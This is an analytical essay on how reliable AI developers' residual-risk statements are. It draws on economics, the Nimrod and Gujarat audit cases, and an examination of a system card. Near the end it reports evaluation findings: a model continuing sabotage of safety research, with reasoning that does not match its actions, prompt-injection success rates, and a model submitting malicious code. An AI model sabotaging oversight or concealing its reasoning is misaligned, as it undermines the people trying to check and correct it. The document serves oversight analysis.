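# How far AI developers' own statements of remaining risk can be trusted

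## What a residual-risk statement is and why its author's word is in doubt

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, add safeguards, and then publish a residual-risk statement, which is their judgement of how much risk remains. The judgement is usually a short phrase such as "very low". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls residual risk "leftover risk" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. The statements concern severe dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's safety research.

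The company that writes a residual-risk statement also sells the model. It holds nearly all the evidence and benefits when readers feel reassured, while outsiders can check only a little of what it tells them. How much should a customer, a regulator or a member of the public change their view when the company says "the risk is low"? Most of the relevant cases concern Anthropic, because it publishes the most for others to test. Publishing more makes its statements easier to fault than those of a rival that publishes less, but doesn't make them less reliable.

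### The documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests, safeguards and risk judgements. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as publishers, but the name covers different kinds of document. Google mostly issues "model cards", and many of Meta's 22 system cards explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. Developers also write shorter summaries for people who won't read the card. In its September 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader can't learn from this comparison how large the risk from either model is.

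A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older industries; Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write theirs at the end, and to argue in effect that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing bad. People trust an aircraft engine because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed tests. A safety case that only confirms a decision already taken is known in the field as "paper safety", a failure that occurred in aviation with the British Nimrod aircraft. AI developers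 began using safety cases only recently. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adoption as limited and the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer makes a case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic published the first one under its current policy in February 2026, and the policy requires another every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which is released with a particular model, a risk report covers all the models the company has on the market, plus any internal-only models that add significantly to certain risks. Anthropic must state the remaining risk for each threat, then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

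Developers first published these documents voluntarily, but law is now shaping them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its safety practices correspond to new requirements in California and the European Union.

### From a test result to "the risk is low"

No test measures the chance of a catastrophe. A test shows something much narrower, such as that a model failed at a long task or behaved well in a staged scenario, and the developer needs a chain of argument to get from that result to a conclusion about the remaining risk.

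Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, sets out such a chain in numbered claims. It addresses the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Anthropic starts with what one should have expected before any testing, given experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and the difficulty of producing a capable model that is subtly misaligned. It then concludes from pre-release tests that the model has no dangerous and coherent goals of its own, though it misbehaves in limited ways in some contexts. Anthropic also argues that training had not simply taught the model to pass these tests. It next claims that the model could not have undermined the assessment, partly because the model is unreliable on complex tasks. Another part of the support concerns test awareness, a model's recognition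 that someone is testing it, which makes the test results weaker evidence. The report concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

Each link requires a judgement that the raw results don't settle, and some links are better supported than others. In a pilot report the year before, Anthropic (2025) assessed, for each possible pathway to catastrophe, how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, from its apparent values, and from the company's ability to notice and respond. Some of the evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would take a long, reliable and undetected effort, but less about harms that a single action could cause, a difference that readers miss if they see only the final phrase.

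The final phrase, "very low", is not a probability, and one reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. The grades are also close enough that a developer can mix them up. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where it had written "low" for a risk rated "very low" in the body (Anthropic, 2026). The difference between the two grades still matters. Two months later, Anthropic raised its risk level to "low" and attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

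OpenAI describes remaining risk by whether it meets a standard, instead of giving it a grade. In 2026 it wrote that the safeguards for its model Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook. OpenAI therefore wrote both the rule and the finding that Astra satisfies it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) proposes a way to tighten this last step. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. The reviewers want the developer to quantify the risk left by each unanswered doubt and justify accepting that risk. They also want it to state how long the safety case holds and what would void it. In their view, a safety case with unanswered doubts can't support a decision to deploy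 unless the developer justifies accepting the remaining risk.

### A lie, a selection or a mistake

A developer's statement that "the risk is low" can mislead in three ways. The developer may know that the risk is higher and say otherwise. It may say only true things but publish the tests that went well and describe the rest vaguely or not at all. Or it may believe what it says and be wrong.

Outright lies are the easiest to condemn and probably the rarest, since many employees would know about them. Selective reporting is harder to identify. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can make even a rigorous test misleading, and that companies under evaluation have strong reasons to do it. The paper scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, from developers and outside testers, giving 0 to 2 points for how fully each report covered each of nine topics.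 The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on what access the evaluators had and 0.15, the lowest score, on who chose and paid them. A suspicious reader would ask about those last two topics first. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were, so they suggest that there was room for selective reporting but don't show that it happened.

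Honest error may well be the largest of the three. The science of testing these models is immature, and the models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer can also reason badly from sound results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research was very low and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a reader who accepted it because of the argument would have lacked adequate evidence for it.

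A reader can't tell from the statement alone whether its author lied, reported results selectively or made a mistake. Detecting a lie requires comparing the statement with what people inside the company knew, and detecting selective reporting requires seeing the results the statement leaves out. Finding a mistake requires new experiments or a reader who doesn't share the author's assumptions.

### What pushes a developer's judgement, and what holds it back

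Developers have clear incentives to understate risk. A company earns nothing from a model it holds back, it loses customers to rivals when it misses a release date, and its investors dislike hearing that the product may be catastrophic. These incentives can bias a statement even when the writer is acting in good faith, because someone who has worked for months toward a launch will find the reassuring reading of an ambiguous result a bit more natural than the alarming one.

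Anthropic concedes in its own policy that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The policy also leaves the decision to people who feel those commercial pressures. Staff experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Their decision then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar dangers anyway.

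There is still a decent argument for letting developers assess themselves. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA said that insiders have the best access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was more mature than external evaluation. A software trade group told the agency that requiring companies to publish their internal assessments would make them less thorough, because companies would look less hard for problems they had to disclose. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving.

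Developers also have reasons to state the remaining risk accurately. Anthropic has to report to the same readers again within six months, and it would lose credibility with all of them if events had contradicted its earlier statement. Many people join these companies because they worry about AI, and they can object or leave. Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who could notice a false sentence. Companies also sometimes accept visible costs, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen protections. Because a delay costs money, it is better evidence of concern than a written statement.

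Candour can build trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, said he had at first been sceptical of such documents but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His approval depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Reputation and staff conscience discourage falsehoods that are likely to come out. They do much less to prevent omissions that nobody notices, and almost nothing to prevent mistakes that everyone at the company shares.

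### What economists say about claims from interested parties

Economists studied this situation long before AI companies existed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who can say anything without penalty and a receiver whose action affects them both. Later writers call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour) the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

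In a standard numerical example, the true risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator sets precautions to match its best estimate of the risk. The developer wants some precautions too, since a catastrophe would also hurt it, but it always wants them lower than the true risk by a fixed amount *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the developer can credibly send at most two messages: "low" for any risk from 0 to 0.7, and "high" for anything above. The regulator responds to each message by setting precautions at the middle of its range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose true risk is exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, halfway between those two levels, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers to say "low" if its risk is below 0.7 and "high" if its risk is above 0.7, so the arrangement is stable.

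The boundary in this two-message arrangement sits at ½ + 2*b*. If the bias *b* rises to 0.2, "low" covers everything up to 0.9. At 0.25 or above, "low" covers the whole scale and gives the regulator no information. No one in the model is fooled, because the regulator knows the developer's bias and discounts for it, but the bias still reduces the information the regulator receives. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture notes on cheap talk, the sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical, and talk is worthless when they are directly opposed. The interests of AI developers and the public fall somewhere in between.

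Misreporting usually has some cost for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this cost, which might come from audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. The higher the cost, the less senders exaggerate and the more readers learn. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to recommend shares too warmly when their employer also does business with the company under review. The model implies that readers who expect exaggeration will discount even honest claims, so a developer that accurately calls a risk "moderate" leads them to think it is high.

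Theory is more hopeful about claims that people can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the label promises at least six, buyers infer exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they infer that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore discloses how many there are. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman, because buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable.

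If this held for AI, no one would need to force developers to disclose anything, because a missing test result would be as damning as a bad one. It may roughly hold for some items. For example, people notice when a company leaves out a well-known benchmark that it reported for its last three models.

Grossman's result doesn't hold for the residual-risk statement itself, as his own discussion shows. It needs claims that a third party can easily verify afterwards, like the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no one can verify because it isn't detailed enough. "The risk is low" is much closer to the doctor's claim. Outsiders also don't know what the developer has counted, since they can't list the tests it ran or might have run. And a developer can have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's policy allows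 it to redact material from the public version for legal reasons, trade secrets, privacy and public safety, so a redacted passage about weapons may hide a frightening result or only instructions for making them. Anthropic does promise to mark each redaction and to try to give a short reason, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Grossman's second device, for qualities that buyers can't verify, was a warranty. A car maker can't prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a maker of bad cars can't afford to make that promise. Warranties work badly for catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare that years without one prove little, and the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

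Readers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that in laboratory games, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Such feedback is hard to get about a disaster that has not happened yet. Silence about risk is also common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a survey of model cards published up to 2024, found that about 85% of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had nothing substantive in it. Many of the developers were probably just lazy, but a reader can't tell which ones were hiding a risk.

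### How much the word "low" is worth

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that before anyone speaks, the chance that a new model carries high risk is 10%. When the risk really is low, the developer says "low" 98% of the time. When the risk is high it still says "low" 70% of the time. Take 1,000 such models. Of the 900 with low risk, 882 get the label "low". So do 70 of the 100 with high risk. That makes 952 reassuring statements, 70 of them wrong:

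(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.070 / 0.952 ≈ 7.4%

The statement lowers a careful reader's estimate of the chance of high risk only from 10% to 7.4%. If outside checks cut the share of developers with dangerous models who can say "low" from 70% to 20%, only 20 of the 902 reassuring statements are wrong, and the chance of high risk after hearing "low" falls to 2.2%. The same statement is then better evidence because a developer with a dangerous model could publish it less often. An admission of high risk is informative even without checks, since it raises the chance from 10% to 62.5%.

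The 70% includes lies, selection and honest mistakes. The difference doesn't matter for the reader's purposes, but it matters a lot to anyone choosing a remedy. If 10 of the 70 points were lies and 40 were mistakes, a law that stopped every lie and did nothing else would reduce the 7.4% only to 6.4%. Nobody knows the true figures for any real company, and the most anyone can do is look at cases where somebody managed to check.

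Misplaced trust in a risk statement does harm by leading people to drop precautions. A business that buys access to a model can use the system card to decide which protections to add, and if the card understates a danger, the business leaves a protection out. Regulators may turn their attention elsewhere, and employees may set aside their doubts. Suppose a buyer pays for extra monitoring whenever the chance of high risk is above 5%, and would monitor if there were no statement. If the buyer takes an unchecked "low" at face value, it stops monitoring when the real chance is 7.4%, which leaves it less safe than if it had heard nothing. With the checks in place, the chance after a "low" would be 2.2%, and the buyer would be right to stop.

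People have proposed four main ways to make it harder for a developer to publish a false reassurance about remaining risk. Precommitted thresholds are capability or risk levels that the developer announces in advance, together with what it will do on reaching them. They leave it less room to decide what counts as low risk once the results are in. In external review, an outside body reads the developer's argument, ideally unredacted, and publishes its own judgement. The reviewer can catch omissions and mistakes as well as lies. Whistleblower channels give employees a protected way to report danger or a false statement, and employees are often the only people who know that a statement is false. Liability penalises a material misstatement, meaning one important enough to affect the decisions of those who rely on it. This directly deters lying, but it has less effect on a developer that believed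 what it wrote.

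## Two cases from outside AI: the Nimrod safety case and the Gujarat pollution audits

AI developers have published residual-risk statements for only a few years, and no catastrophe has yet tested one. Other fields have longer records of interested parties vouching for safety. In Britain, a lawyer criticised in detail the safety case for a military aircraft after the aircraft exploded. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists measured how often pollution auditors misreported when factories hired them, and then changed who hired them. The Gujarat study provides stronger evidence about cause and effect because it was a randomised experiment, while the British inquiry examined a single disaster with hindsight.

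### Who wrote the Nimrod safety case, and who was meant to check it

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew from 1969. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, had just refuelled in the air over southern Afghanistan when its crew got a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. Six minutes later the aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had got into a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system, and it caught fire when it touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines.

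The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. A safety case should have exposed the danger. Military regulations had required one for every aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod's was finished in 2005, a year before the explosion. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on it would have prevented the loss.

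BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. A Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet carried out the third. As BAE's customer, the team was also supposed to supervise BAE's work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, listed as H73, carried both labels. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. This was fairly pure selective reporting, because nobody asked whether the duct was safe and BAE didn't have to claim that it was.

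Anyone who read BAE's reports could have seen the gap, but the ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then worked through the unresolved hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to the trade publication Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

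QinetiQ's failure matters for any scheme that relies on outside reviewers. It was advising the ministry and had no obvious reason to please BAE, whose work it was checking, but it still failed because it didn't read the documents.

### How the belief that the aircraft was safe shaped the work

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they saw the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an account on the website Human Factors 101 by a safety specialist whom Haddon-Cave consulted, describes the result as archaeology, in which people dug out old design documents that showed the aircraft was safe and did not look for ways it might not be. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but nobody considered what this meant for the safety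 case.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the regulator that Britain set up after the disaster, lists the mistakes that followed. Several are startling:

- The authors of the safety case counted on a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment. There wasn't one.
- They wrote that the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact crews used it routinely in flight, to supply an extra air conditioning system.
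- They relied on insulation around the ducts, which had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing altogether in others.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 it was having one a fortnight.

A conversation with someone who flew or repaired the aircraft would have revealed most of these errors. But none of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. It could be read in full only on one computer terminal at a BAE site. According to the manual, one error can also make another harder to notice, since a reader who believes that a compartment has a fire suppression system has less reason to think hard about fires there.

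Checking the aircraft against its design wouldn't have been enough either. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 broke. The fuel most probably came from an overflow valve that was working as designed, as was the duct that ignited it. The valve sat just in front of the compartment, and earlier flights had shown that fuel spilled from it during refuelling could run back along the fuselage and seep back inside. The danger came from the combination of two working parts, which is easy to miss when people assess hazards one at a time.

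Hindsight makes some of this look worse than it was. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had killed the crew, while the people grading H73 had a long list of hazards, most of which never hurt anyone. That excuses the grade they gave, but not signing off reports they had not read or relying on safety equipment that was not there. The Nimrod was not an isolated case. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway companies relied too much on outside consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case itself was any good.

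### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, told an oil industry conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. They covered eight areas, including procurement, ageing aircraft and the ministry's relationship with its contractors. The central recommendation was a new authority for military airworthiness, independent of the people who operate the aircraft. He wanted safety policy to be set, audited and enforced independently. He also wanted strong leadership, simpler rules, more attention to people than to paperwork, and a "questioning culture" in which staff keep asking "what if?" and "can you prove it?".

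He proposed keeping safety cases but making each one concise document for its aircraft, updated throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. He also wanted to rename the document a "Risk Case", because the old name encouraged authors to assume the aircraft was safe. He would define it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable"). This standard is more honest than requiring proof that the aircraft is safe, though it is less demanding.

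The new name did not last. Feakins and colleagues point out that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the military's manual still uses the term "safety case". They mention this because some AI researchers have since suggested that reviewers should read a risk case alongside a developer's safety case, whereas Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case.

Haddon-Cave's advice to bring safety cases "in-house" meant moving the work from the manufacturer to the armed forces and their regulator. An AI developer could easily misread it as an argument for self-assessment. Aircrew know how an aircraft behaves in practice, and they can die if it fails. An AI developer is the manufacturer, and often the main operator too. Its engineers have the practical knowledge that Haddon-Cave wanted in the safety case, but they work for the company that sells the product.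 His reasons therefore support letting those engineers contribute to the safety case while someone outside the company is responsible for it.

Haddon-Cave's review was set up with less independence than one might expect. Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* notes that it had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Pennington still thought its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. The review criticised ten individuals at the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ by name. But it did so after 14 deaths, with the public watching. A reviewer who works before anything has gone wrong gets much less support for an unwelcome finding.

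The Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail, but estimating how much a different arrangement would have helped requires many similar cases and a comparison group.

### Gujarat: auditors whom the factories hired

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

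Few people trusted the audit reports, even though the rules for auditors were strict. Every audit team needed people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

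Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to find out how bad the problem was and whether different incentives would fix it (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions. Most of the plants were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

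To learn the true emissions, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same points soon after the auditors' visits. At plants under the old system, the researchers did this near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors.

The pattern is clearest for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 93% of plants under the old system met the legal limit, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have been inventing readings that were low enough to pass and too ordinary to attract attention. They did this even for some plants whose emissions were well below the limit, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring.

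Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the repeat measurements met the standard, compared with about 84.5% of the auditors' readings, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. So at least 34% of the auditors' passing results were false (28.8 of every 84.5). A reader who knew only the overall record would have put the chance that a given reading broke the limit at 44%. A passing result lowered that to 34% at best, which made the reports nearly worthless.

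### What happened when the factories no longer chose

The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew this could happen but not when. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

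False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. For plants in the new system, the arithmetic above gives a minimum share of false passing results of 8%, down from about 34%. Some misreporting continued, though. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could test whether the new scheme had simply attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. These firms had the skill to measure pollution all along and used it when the arrangement rewarded them for it.

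The experiment does not show which part of the package changed what auditors reported. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that the parts would work alone. Without checks, auditors could take higher pay and still report inaccurately, and checks do less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired again. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system just when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay mattered, though the researchers had not randomised that change. The finding that who selects and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports is therefore solid for the package as a whole, which included checks on the auditors' work.

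Factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

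The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants above the limit but below one and a half times it, the regulator did so in under 10% of cases.

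### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The lesson about hiring applies most directly to AI. A developer chooses which outside evaluators to invite and whether to invite them again, so even an evaluator that refuses a fee has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Gujarat's auditors had to be qualified, were subject to rotation rules and could lose their licences, yet at least a third of their passing results were false. Professional standards for AI evaluators would probably not be enough either if developers still controlled the appointments. Staufer and colleagues found that readers of AI evaluation reports can seldom tell who appointed the evaluator.

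The Gujarat system would be hard to copy exactly in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few outside groups can assess them. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar plants. An evaluator may also need months to learn how an AI developer works. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial auditing and suggested that longer assignments might suit such fields better. A regulator or a shared fund could still choose the evaluator and pay for the work.

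Outsiders can re-measure some of what developers publish, much as the colleges re-measured wastewater. A team with the right access could repeat a random fifth of the tests in a system card, such as tests of how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how often a monitor catches planted sabotage. Surprise helps less here than it did in Gujarat. An unannounced visit can catch a factory that runs its filters only when it expects an auditor, but a model may recognise a test from its content even if nobody announced it.

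The chance of a rare catastrophe can't be re-measured at all. Suppose a developer says that the yearly chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 50. Ten years without a disaster would be 99% likely if the developer were right, and still 82% likely if the true figure were one in 50, so a clean decade is very weak evidence for either figure. Relying on such a record was the mistake behind "safe anyway", and AI developers have even less excuse for it, since they replace their models every few months and much of the record concerns systems that nobody uses any more. The accuracy bonus wouldn't work here either. The researchers could pay auditors for accuracy because a second reading was available within days, but nobody can check a reviewer's "very low" against the true risk.

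Outsiders can check the smaller claims on which the final judgement rests. No one could have measured the probability that a Nimrod would explode, but a mechanic could have counted fuel leaks, and anyone who looked could have seen that the compartment had no fire suppression. An AI developer's argument also includes claims that can be checked, such as that a monitor covers all internal use of a model or that staff investigate every alert. If several of these are false, a reader should distrust the conclusion, even without a better estimate. If all of them are true, somebody still has to judge whether together they justify the word "low". The Nimrod's designers, for example, would have passed a check of each part on its own.

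Someone also has to act on accurate reports. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants most likely to face that penalty were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator also had a numerical limit for each pollutant, so everyone could agree on what counted as a violation. There is no such limit for catastrophic risk from AI. An outside reviewer can find a developer's safety argument inadequate, but the finding changes the risk only if it reaches someone able and willing to hold the model back.

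## What a system card lets a reader check: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most of what outsiders can check about an AI model is in its system card. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was released only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both and is 319 pages long, but most readers probably read only the two-page executive summary at the start.

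Anthropic wrote in the summary that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 (an earlier public model), slightly worse than Mythos Preview (its restricted predecessor), and better than every other Claude model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour "low".

Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card makes the model look better than the evidence warrants. The researchers say results got worse on sabotage of safety research, conversations about self-harm, and resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads). They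 accept that Anthropic reported all three, but say it gave them little prominence under a reassuring headline.

The card's own figures allow a check. In this table a higher number is better only in the last row.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the executive summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues sabotage of safety research that is already under way | 14% | 2% | 1% | No |
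| Falls for prompt injection while browsing, with the safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |
| Falls for prompt injection while coding, without safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% | Yes, as between the other two |
| Falls for prompt injection within 100 attempts on an outside benchmark | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes, as the best result yet |
| Responds appropriately throughout a long conversation about self-harm | 54% | 70% | 61% | Yes, as "some regressions" |

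The summary omits the two results that compare worst with both earlier models. This supports the critics, though the details make their case less clear-cut.

### Sabotage, prompt injection and self-harm

The sabotage figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested a pre-release version. AISI set the model to work as an AI research assistant and looked for attempts to undermine safety research. The model made none when it started from scratch. AISI then gave it the opening of a work session, written by AISI, in which the model had already begun sabotaging the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time. Among those cases where the opening included reasoning, the model's own reasoning didn't match its actions 69% of the time, which AISI counts as covert behaviour.

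Simula reports this result as showing that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions. That ratio is correct for the comparison with Mythos Preview, but it is 14 for the comparison with Opus 4.8. Simula's summary omits the most important caveat, which is that the result holds only after a pre-written bad start. The critics' headline also makes the evidence sound worse than it is.

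Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the behaviour "actively dangerous", because the testers wrote the bad beginning, and that it had seen similar results with earlier models. AISI was unsure what the finding meant for real use but called the increase noteworthy, because a model might drift into misbehaviour by small steps and then fail to stop. AISI had also found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6, so this was the second Mythos model in a row to do worse. Anthropic's and AISI's readings are both defensible, but the summary should have mentioned a change this large. Anthropic mentioned the direction of the change on page 53 and gave the numbers on page 130.

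The tests that started from scratch and found no sabotage also covered only sabotage of research. In a separate AISI test that July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

The critics are right about prompt injection in browsing and only partly right about it elsewhere. Mythos 5 was slightly more vulnerable than Mythos Preview when coding or operating a computer, but far less vulnerable than Opus 4.8. In the browser, with the safeguards Anthropic was then using, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. Anthropic nevertheless called Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's core model, its most robust generally available model. That was not true of browsing when it published the card. Anthropic had built stronger safeguards that cut successful attacks to zero in the same test, but it was only planning to deploy them.

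The one prompt-injection result in the card's summary, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, was the least informative. Claude models had scored at or near the top of that benchmark for several releases. Anthropic also warned in the body of the card that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The self-harm results depend on where someone uses the model. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of long test conversations when reached directly through Anthropic's programming interface, and in 96% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions. The summary's claim that such instructions had "largely dealt with" the problem is fair for Claude.ai users. The lower figure applies to a counselling service that another business builds on Fable 5, unless the business writes similar instructions, as Anthropic recommends. The test was small, with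 a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the drop from Mythos Preview's 70% to Fable 5's 58% could partly be chance. Anthropic's experts also judged the responses slightly weaker, partly because the model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker.

### Where the card was blunt

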